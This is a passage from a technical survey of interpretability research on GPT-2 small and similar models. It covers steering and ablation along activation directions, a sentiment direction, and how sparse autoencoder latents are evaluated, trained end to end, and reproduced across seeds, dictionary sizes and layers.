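addition: x′ = x + c d

replacement: x′ = x − (x · d) d + (x_other · d) d

Here c is a number that the researcher chooses, and x_other is the stream vector from a different text. For x = (5, 10) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 11, and the results are:

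| Intervention | New vector | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Addition with c = 3 | (6.8, 12.4) | 14 |
| Replacement, if the other text's projection is −4 | (−4, −2) | −4 |

Ablation shows whether the model relies on the direction. But it sets the projection to zero, which can be an abnormal value, for example if the projection lies between 10 and 12 on almost all text. *Mean ablation* avoids this by setting the projection to its average. Addition shows whether more of the direction changes the output in the expected way, though with a large enough c almost any direction will disrupt the model. Replacement uses a projection from a real text, so it is less likely to create an activation that would never normally occur, but it requires pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest.

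To ablate an SAE latent, researchers usually subtract what the decoder adds for it, x′ = x − z d, where z is the latent's activation and d is its decoder direction. The projection onto d is rarely zero afterward. In the earlier three-latent example, latent 2 had an activation of 0.9 but a projection of 2.2. Subtracting 0.9 would leave 1.3, most of which comes from latent 1, whose direction overlaps with latent 2's.

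All these interventions need a control, because any change to the stream has some effect. The usual control is a random direction, and the choice of random direction matters a great deal.

### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) started with a property, sentiment, and looked for its direction, instead of training a dictionary and interpreting the results. They used a template to write short positive film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and negative versions with words like "horrible" and "hated". The simplest of their five methods for finding the direction subtracts the average stream vector at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones. The most elaborate, *distributed alignment search*, adjusts a direction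 until replacing the projection onto it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.024 with a random direction. The directions also tracked sentiment outside the template. Among the OpenWebText tokens with the most extreme projections, the sign of the projection matched GPT-4's classification of the token's sentiment in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. The projection also depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the projection of "doubt" was negative at first and became positive in later layers.

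These results are still only correlations. For a causal test, Tigges and colleagues used replacement on pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment. They first traced the task to nine attention heads, some of which copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", where other heads pick it up. They then replaced the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb:

| What they replaced | Predictions that flipped | Drop in the logit difference |
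|---|---|---|
| The sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

A single direction therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the achievable drop in the logit difference, though the rest of the activation also matters.

Shifting the stream along a direction gave similar results. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of a positive review and subtracted increasing multiples of the sentiment direction from the first layer's stream. The continuations gradually turned negative, and at a multiple of 17 they were extremely negative but not completely incoherent. This test used only one prompt.

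The comparison with a random direction comes from a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. Replacement along a random direction flipped none of the template reviews, while the four simpler methods flipped 73% to 86% and distributed alignment search flipped them all. On real film reviews, the simpler methods flipped only 12% to 17%, distributed alignment search 53.5% and the random direction 0.6%. Directions learned from a template therefore also affect the model on natural text, but much less. Tigges and colleagues warn that distributed alignment search may overfit or produce unnatural activations, so its higher scores don't necessarily mean that it found a direction closer to the one the model uses.

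It is also uncertain whether sentiment is one feature. In GPT-2 small, letting distributed alignment search use more dimensions improved its results on the film reviews but not on a different kind of sentence. This supports the single direction, but Tigges and colleagues suspect that sentiment would split into more specific kinds on closer study.

### Neurons that write the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues also compared the sentiment direction with the output weights of GPT-2 small's neurons. Most neurons had cosines close to zero, but a few had far higher ones than a bell curve would allow. Several of these were easy to interpret:

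| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, neuron 1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| Layer 5, neuron 671 | Negative words after "didn't", "doesn't" and similar |
| Layer 6, neuron 828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| Layer 6, neuron 1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

All four neurons respond to places where the sentiment reverses. That fits the observation that "doubt" becomes positive over several layers, and it suggests that many specific neurons update one general direction. An analyst would need to study both, because the neurons alone look like scattered rules about negation and the direction alone does not show how the model applies those rules.

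The evidence for this is anecdotal. The researchers picked these neurons from the extremes of the distribution. They traced the inputs of neuron 1605 back through earlier layers, but did not ablate the neurons to see whether the sentiment direction or the prediction changed.

### Editing names in the Mary-and-John task

An SAE should ideally let an analyst change one fact in the model's activations and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on the Mary-and-John task. They describe each sentence by three facts: the correct answer ("Mary"), the repeated name ("John") and which of the two comes first. They then compute a vector for each possible value of each fact:

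vector for the answer "Mary" = average activation when the answer is "Mary" − average activation overall

An activation should then be roughly the overall average plus three vectors, one per fact. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", they subtract one vector and add another:

edited activation = activation − vector for "Mary" + vector for "Anna"

They did this inside the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, for example at the heads' outputs. Their results are therefore evidence about SAEs for GPT-2 small, but not directly about the published residual-stream sets.

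The test compared the model's prediction after each edit with its prediction when the entire activation came from a sentence with the new fact. For edits with labelled vectors, the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, the model often made the same prediction without any edit, so agreement there is little evidence that the edits worked.

Makelov and colleagues then tried the same edits with SAE latents. For each sentence, they searched for a limited number of latents to remove and add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target. The search did not use the latents' meanings, so an SAE could pass even if it divided the sentence into concepts other than the researchers' three.

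| Dictionary | Size of the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vectors | One removed, one added | Over 80% agreement for every fact |
| SAE trained on task sentences | Up to 6 latents | Could change the order of the names, and the answer to a small extent |
| SAE trained on OpenWebText | Often 32 latents or more | Needed this many for a clear effect, and often replaced nearly the whole reconstruction |

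As a control, they trained SAEs on the task sentences with decoder directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs, so training the directions helps. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on OpenWebText, which are the closest to the kind researchers publish. This is a poor result for general-purpose SAEs, although the SAEs with random directions had the advantage of an encoder trained on the task.

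The comparison also favours the labelled vectors, because the researchers built them from the three facts they already knew mattered. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, and newer designs might do better.

Many of the latents matched a simple description, such as one name in one position. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the latents with good descriptions preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them did much of the damage that mean ablation did. The model therefore used these latents, but changing a few of them did not reliably change one fact.

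One reason may be that an SAE can miss a direction that matters. In one of the name-mover heads in layer 10, the answer and the repeated name each affect the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many latents for individual answers but very few for individual repeated names. The labelled vectors for the answers were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank them in the activations and trained new SAEs, these learned more latents for the repeated names. They call this *feature occlusion*. Because larger components contribute more to squared error, a small difference in size was enough to make the SAEs miss a feature of similar importance to the output. The SAEs also tended to split the order of the names, which has only two values, into many latents with no clear meaning.

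### A latent that marks failures without causing them

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found latent 17,491, labelled "cryptographic keys", by looking for latents that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on the same task. The model got 239 of their 300 sentences right. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and 19 of the other 255. Of the 146 latents that differed significantly between failures and successes, latent 17,491 differed most. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes.

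When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution at every token of the 45 sentences, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. Ablation should have raised that number if the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys and this confusion was disrupting its choice of name.

The ablation rules out the simple explanation that this one latent causes the failures, but the word "keys" could still contribute to them. The next nine latents on the list distinguished failures almost as well, so the stream probably carries the same information in many latents, and removing one leaves the others. Earlier layers may also have caused the failures before the stream reached layer 8.

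Another possible explanation is that many of the failures did not involve the wrong name. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, but "the" is also a natural continuation after "gave the keys to", as in "the guard". Wang and colleagues, who reported 99.3%, only compared the scores of the two names.

Two further checks weaken the case for the latent. A classifier using the 768 raw stream coordinates predicted failures as well as one using the 100 best latents. When the researchers generated new sets of sentences from five random seeds, "the keys" had a failure rate between 75% and 93% in every set. But latent 17,491 was the best marker of the failures only once, so the best marker depended on the sample. The latents did make the problem easy to notice, which a classifier on raw coordinates would not have done.

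### Whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful

Ablation studies like these test the part of an activation that an SAE captures. The part it misses, x − x̂, also affects the model, and researchers have disagreed about whether leaving it out does more harm than its size would suggest.

Gurnee, who led the study of universal neurons, raised the issue in a post from March 2024 under the name wesg (2024), *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. He measured how far an SAE's reconstruction lies from the original activation, then moved the original by the same distance in a random direction:

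SAE version: x′ = x̂

random version: x′ = x + |x − x̂| r, where r is a random vector of length 1

He compared the effects on the model's output using the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 if they are identical. If a model's probabilities for two tokens change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. In every layer of GPT-2 small, the SAE's error caused a divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large as the random one did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites this result in its own study of what SAEs miss.

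If the finding held up, it would mean SAEs systematically lose information the model uses. Commenters on the post suggested a simpler explanation. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a random direction spreads its length over all 768 dimensions, including many that later layers hardly use.

This could easily produce a factor of that size. Suppose later layers respond to only 192 dimensions, a quarter of the total. A random error has about a quarter of its squared length in those dimensions, while an error confined to them has all of it. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the confined error would raise it about four times as much as a random error of the same length. An SAE's errors lie largely in the directions where activations vary, so they could do more damage than random ones even if nothing is wrong with the SAE.

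A fairer baseline accounts for the shape of the activations, for example by drawing random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced an improved baseline for the choice of direction and found that the KL divergence from SAE errors was no longer abnormally high compared with it.

Their result removes the main reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusual, but the errors raise the model's loss by the same amount whichever baseline is used. The choice of baseline also matters for any claim that a published direction has a stronger effect than a random one. A direction may have a stronger effect than uniformly random directions only because it lies in the part of the space that the model uses.

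### Training an autoencoder to preserve the output

If ordinary SAEs spend latents on things that the model ignores, one remedy is to change what they train for. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE into GPT-2 small during training, let the reconstruction pass through the remaining layers, and penalise the SAE for changing the final probabilities. The language model's own weights stay fixed. They compare three losses, where S is the sparsity penalty on the latents:

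ordinary: squared error at this layer + S

end-to-end: KL divergence of the output + S

end-to-end with later layers: KL divergence of the output + squared error at the later layers + S

In the second version, the SAE only has to match the final probabilities, so it could take shortcuts. For example, it could write a direction that makes later neurons promote "court" even though the original model never uses that direction for legal text. The third version makes such shortcuts harder by also requiring the later layers' activations to match. No version of end-to-end training requires the SAE to rebuild the layer it reads, so the SAE can drop whatever later layers don't use.

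Braun and colleagues trained these SAEs, which Apollo Research released, on the stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, with 46,080 latents each. To compare them, they chose SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Latents that fire | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
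| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, end-to-end SAEs with an average of 27.5 to 36.8 active latents preserved the model's predictions as well as an ordinary SAE with 69.4. The match was less close at layer 10, where both end-to-end SAEs raised the loss somewhat more than the ordinary one. When the average number of active latents (L0) was the same, the end-to-end SAEs at layer 6 raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAEs did.

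Braun and colleagues can be criticised for training the new SAEs on nearly the same quantity that they used to judge them. They respond that an explanation of a network should account for its behaviour, so this is the right quantity to optimise. That is reasonable for the reconstruction as a whole, but preserving the output with fewer latents doesn't show that each latent corresponds to something the model computes.

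When Braun and colleagues retrained the plain end-to-end SAE from a different random seed, it preserved the output equally well but learned quite different directions. Its activations in later layers were also far from the original model's. Evidently, many sets of directions can produce the right probabilities, but at most a few of them can describe how GPT-2 small produces those probabilities. The version that also matches later layers learned similar directions from both seeds, as the ordinary SAE did, and its reconstruction error in the last layers was almost the same as the ordinary SAE's. It is therefore the better of the two new methods for finding directions to study, although it needs slightly more active latents at layer 6.

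Some directions from end-to-end training closely match one in the ordinary dictionary, while another group is very different from anything in it. The directions within each end-to-end dictionary are also less similar to one another than those in the ordinary SAE. The average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.04 lower for the version with later layers and 0.166 lower for the plain version. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary SAEs split features into fine distinctions that help to rebuild the stream but matter less to the prediction. They also found a direction in layer 10 that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully, although it had little effect on the output. The version with later layers left it out.

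The new latents were at least as easy to explain, judging by automated interpretability scores for about 200 latents from each SAE. Ordinary SAEs and the version with later layers scored about the same when their L0 was similar. When their loss increase was similar, the version with later layers scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. The explanations and scores relied on the strongest activations, so they could have missed other meanings.

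End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training because every step runs the rest of the language model. Giving the ordinary method more training data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve it, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the end-to-end method's advantage. But the ordinary SAEs used an L1 penalty, and the advantage might be smaller over SAEs that use TopK.

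Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along individual SAE directions and found that directions from end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more than those from ordinary SAEs. Directions from sparser SAEs, those with a lower L0, had stronger effects. These findings are compatible with the results of Braun and colleagues, who tested how well a whole set of active latents preserves the output. But the phrase "functionally important" in the title of Braun and colleagues' paper describes the set better than it describes each direction in it.

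### Ablating neurons and latents for storytelling

Liu and colleagues, in their study of storytelling, ablated both neurons and SAE latents in GPT-2 small and measured the two in the same way. They rated texts from 1 to 5 for how much they resemble a narrative. Using 13,530 texts rated by language models, they selected every neuron and every latent whose average activation had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the rating. They then ablated each set as a whole on 394 other texts, rated by people, and checked whether the loss rose more on the more narrative texts:

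| Ablated set | Number of units | Share of all such units | Correlation between loss increase and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 2,534 | 6.9% | 0.84 |
| Random neurons | 2,534 | 6.9% | −0.04 |
| Selected latents | 695 | 0.2% | 0.83 |
| Random latents | 695 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

Neurons did as well as latents on this measure, but it took about four times as many of them to reach the same correlation. This suggests that neurons can be useful for causal work despite being mixed, at least when an analyst can use thousands of them together.

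The researchers strengthened the design by choosing the units on one set of texts, testing them on another, and averaging over ten random sets. But the correlation only shows how consistently the increase in loss follows the rating, not how large the increase is. Loss increases of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would give the same correlation as increases of 1, 2 and 3. One set of units could therefore affect the model's loss far more than the other without the table showing it.

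The random sets are also a weak control, because they match the selected ones only in number. The SAEs, from OpenAI, have 32 of about 32,768 latents active per token in each layer, so a random set of 695 would contain fewer than one active latent per token across the whole model, and removing it does almost nothing. The selected units are more active on narrative texts by definition, so ablating them removes more from those texts. Damage would probably increase somewhat with the rating even if the units had no special connection to storytelling. The explanation for one of the selected latents is about full stops and commas. A stronger control would use units that are equally active on the same texts but respond to something else.

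Ablating a neuron and ablating a latent are also different operations. Setting a neuron to zero removes only what that neuron writes, and other neurons can still write the same direction. Subtracting a latent from the stream removes its share of the direction regardless of which heads and neurons wrote it, and Liu and colleagues did this after every layer. Ablating a latent might therefore have a larger effect simply because it removes contributions from more components.

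That may have contributed to their results in larger models, where latents did better. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.86 for latents and 0.65 for neurons, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.84 and 0.65. Liu and colleagues also asked these two models to write stories, which were rated for agency, meaning how far a text centres on characters who act. Ablating the selected latents in Gemma lowered this rating by 1.86 points, compared with 0.67 for the selected neurons and 0.36 for random latents. They caution that the larger effect doesn't by itself show that residual-stream directions are more important than neurons.

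## Whether different runs, sizes and layers give the same directions

If a published direction is one of the units in which GPT-2 small computes, someone who trains another SAE on the same activations should find it again. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the *canonical* set of units that many researchers hoped SAEs would find. The set would be unique and complete, and its units would be atomic, meaning that none of them breaks down into smaller ones. They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set, and much of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

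### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 500 in another. Researchers compare decoder directions instead, and often count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Take two invented dictionaries with three directions each:

A1 = (1, 0, 0), A2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), A3 = (0, 0, 1)

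B1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0), B2 = (0, 0.28, 0.96), B3 = (0.6, −0.8, 0)

| Cosine | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

The simplest method finds the closest B direction for each A direction. All three A directions then have a match, but A1 and A2 share the same one. One-to-one matching uses each direction only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, which puts A2 with B1 and A3 with B2. A1 is left with B3, and their cosine of 0.6 is too low to count as a match, so two of the three match. The choice of method hardly matters on real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same SAEs and found nearly identical matched sets.

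A cosine of 0.7 is far above the chance level for a best match, but it is a lenient standard. At 0.7, only about half of a direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along its match, so two "matching" latents can have noticeably different directions.

### Larger dictionaries for layer 8

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8, each with twice as many latents as the one before. These are probably the SAEs that Bloom published in July 2024 for studying feature splitting, since he is a co-author and the training settings match those of his earlier set. Five of the eight show the trend:

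| Latents | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Some of the extra latents come from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen in their one-layer model. There, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting doesn't explain all the extra latents, so a small dictionary is not just a coarser version of a large one, and an analyst can't choose between them only by how much detail they need.

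To test this, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call *stitching*. Suppose a token's activation contains 3 units of a "law" direction and the small SAE already reconstructs all 3. Adding a law latent from the large SAE brings the reconstruction to 6 units and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. Adding a latent for something the small SAE misses lowers the error instead. So latents that raise the error are refined versions of what the small SAE already has, and latents that lower it are new.

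Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so cosine similarity was used as a shortcut. Adding latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the smaller SAE's error, while adding those above 0.7 tended to raise it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest, and adding these cut the error by almost 10%. One of the unmatched latents responds to "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

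The small dictionary is therefore both incomplete and coarse. The refined latents can't just be added to it, but they can be swapped in groups for the related latents already there, which almost always lowers L0. By alternating between adding new latents and swapping in refined ones, Leask and colleagues moved in steps from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288.

They repeated the stitching on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, where the threshold was a cosine similarity of about 0.4. They chose both thresholds by looking at the data, so a cosine similarity that indicates two latents are the same in one model may not do so in another.

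### Breaking a latent into parts

Some refined latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which feature splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that training for sparsity favours latents that represent combinations of features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each shape needs two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so each shape needs only one active latent. This is sparser but adds no information.

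To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. Its training data were the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 small dictionaries. It had 2,304 latents of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. These are some of the results, with model-written descriptions that people then summarised:

| Latent in the large dictionary | Some of its parts |
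|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists; famous people; astronomy; German; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; sports leagues; Ireland; words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o mini used descriptions of a latent's parts to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each part with its closest match from an SAE of similar size only slightly worsened the meta-SAE's reconstructions.

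That is good evidence that many of these latents overlap in systematic ways, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Much of what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%, since there are many other famous German scientists. A direction that is a sum of others can also still be a useful unit, for example if a neuron in layer 9 responds to the whole Einstein direction but to none of its parts alone. The meta-SAE was trained only on decoder directions, so its results don't show whether GPT-2 small has such neurons.

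### General latents with exceptions

Sparsity also causes feature absorption, which is one reason latents miss text that fits their explanations. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation. In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", is active instead.

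Latent 1085 also carries the information about the letter, having absorbed part of the more general latent 6510. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent, but the effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

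This lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains one unit of each. With one latent for each direction, both latents have an activation of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent with the direction (s + t)/√2 and an activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off.

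Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features at right angles. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including some for small Qwen and Llama models, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The main experiments did not include GPT-2 small, but its SAEs probably show absorption too, since it requires only a sparsity incentive and features that form a hierarchy. The tokens on which a general latent fails to fire depend on which specific latents the dictionary contains, so two dictionaries can both have a latent for "starts with S" but differ in whether it fires on "short".

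### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Dictionaries of different sizes might disagree simply because they have different numbers of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoided this by training SAEs of the same size on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE.

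SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents across runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents that recurred had higher explanation scores on average, but some that didn't recur were easy to explain too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.87, but its cosine similarity to the latent paired with it in the other run was just 0.10. An analyst with only one dictionary would miss some interpretable latents that another run would find.

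Whether separately trained SAEs find the same directions in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty, found matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size. Braun and colleagues also found that ordinary L1-trained SAEs learned similar directions from two seeds, even though the seed changed both the sample of text and the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between TopK SAEs on GPT-2 than between L1-trained ones.

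Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest test on GPT-2 small, with 96 TopK SAEs for the stream after layer 7. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They call a latent *stable* if at least 95% of the others had one, and *unstable* if at most 5% did. They ran the same kind of comparison on other designs, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
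|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Another table in the paper gives slightly lower figures for TopK at this layer, with 44.7% of latents stable and 8.0% unstable. Either way, most latents in these SAEs recur in many runs, and a minority are nearly unique to one run.

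More agreement mostly came with less accurate reconstruction, but SAE types with the same accuracy could differ in agreement. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK. With TopK, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4, but only 3% at layer 10. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable at 10 billion tokens.

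### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents in GPT-2 small tend to be rare and to respond to superficial features of the text. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations and 11% of those for stable latents. A typical explanation for an unstable latent was "Tor" at the start of a word, while a typical one for a stable latent was "so as to" and similar phrases. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

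The unstable latents of different runs still resemble one another as a group. In the earlier example, three directions lie in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two. If another run learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees, each new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest old ones. None of them counts as a match, but both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other runs well.

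That shared region is large, however. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. So knowing the region doesn't narrow down the individual directions much.

They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The directions learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the true directions were the same in every run.

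### Making dictionaries agree

One remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several TopK SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, though it did slightly worse on two concept-removal tests. This training also made some of the chosen latents less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions help reconstruction.

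Other groups have tried to make a single run produce latents that other runs would also find, for example by putting the latents in a fixed order of importance or by training on text that the language model generated itself. Gerasimov and colleagues list both among methods that reportedly improve consistency. They also tried a method that ties each latent to examples from the data. It had worked for image models, but they could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text.

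A latent that recurs across seeds is more likely to reflect something GPT-2 small learned, which explanation scores can fail to show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high detection scores, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply.

Directions that recur across runs could still be a poor description of what the model learned. For example, two SAEs that both leave "short" out of "starts with S" would agree with each other but share the same mistake. Of the SAEs in the table above, the L1-trained ones were the most stable but had the least accurate reconstructions.

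### From layer to layer

Since layers only add to the residual stream, one might expect a latent that becomes active at layer 3 to stay active in later layers. This is hard to check with a separate SAE for each layer, because the latents must first be matched across SAEs. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching by training a single TopK SAE on the residual stream from all layers, so the same latent could be active at any layer. They worked mainly with Pythia but also trained such SAEs on GPT-2 small.

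Over 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on any one token most were active at just one. For example, if a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 7 on another, the variance of its layer is 4 across the two tokens but 0 within each. Lawson and colleagues found that the average variance within a token was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's variance across tokens. The pattern looked much the same in GPT-2 small as in Pythia.

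The direction may still be in the stream, though. Lawson and colleagues rescale each activation before passing it to the SAE, so the rescaled size of an unchanged contribution shrinks as the norm of the stream grows. Only 32 latents can be active at a time, so stronger ones may then displace the latent for that direction. The SAE was also not very accurate on GPT-2 small. Its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.76 on average, while none of Bloom's single-layer SAEs raised it by more than about 0.3.

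The directions might instead change their coordinates between layers. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues used a learned transformation to translate each layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates. They did this only for Pythia, and it did not clearly make latents persist across more layers.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared separate SAEs for neighbouring layers of GPT-2. Some directions carried over from one layer to the next, and stable latents, which recur across seeds, were much more likely to have a match than unstable ones.

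### Whether the disagreement counts against directions

Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, answer that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. An analyst who wants to detect legal text may prefer a small dictionary with one broad latent for law, while someone studying how the model distinguishes courts from contracts needs a larger one. When Leask and colleagues used single latents from their GPT-2 small SAEs to classify text in eight datasets, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but it means giving up the claim that any one dictionary lists the model's own parts.

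Disagreement between dictionaries could come from the SAE method, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 small lacks definite directions. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model and Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the true features were definite directions, but the SAEs failed to recover some of them. Methods that start from a chosen property can agree well. For example, Tigges and colleagues used five such methods to find a sentiment direction and got similar results.

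Unlike SAE latents, a model's 36,864 neurons are the same in every analysis, because the weights fix them. If someone retrains the model, most of the neurons change too, and only about 4% of those in a GPT-2 small replica counted as universal. That figure isn't comparable with the 52% of TopK latents that were stable, because those SAEs were all trained on the same model. A fair comparison would also train SAEs on the replicas and match latents by their activations, as Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons.

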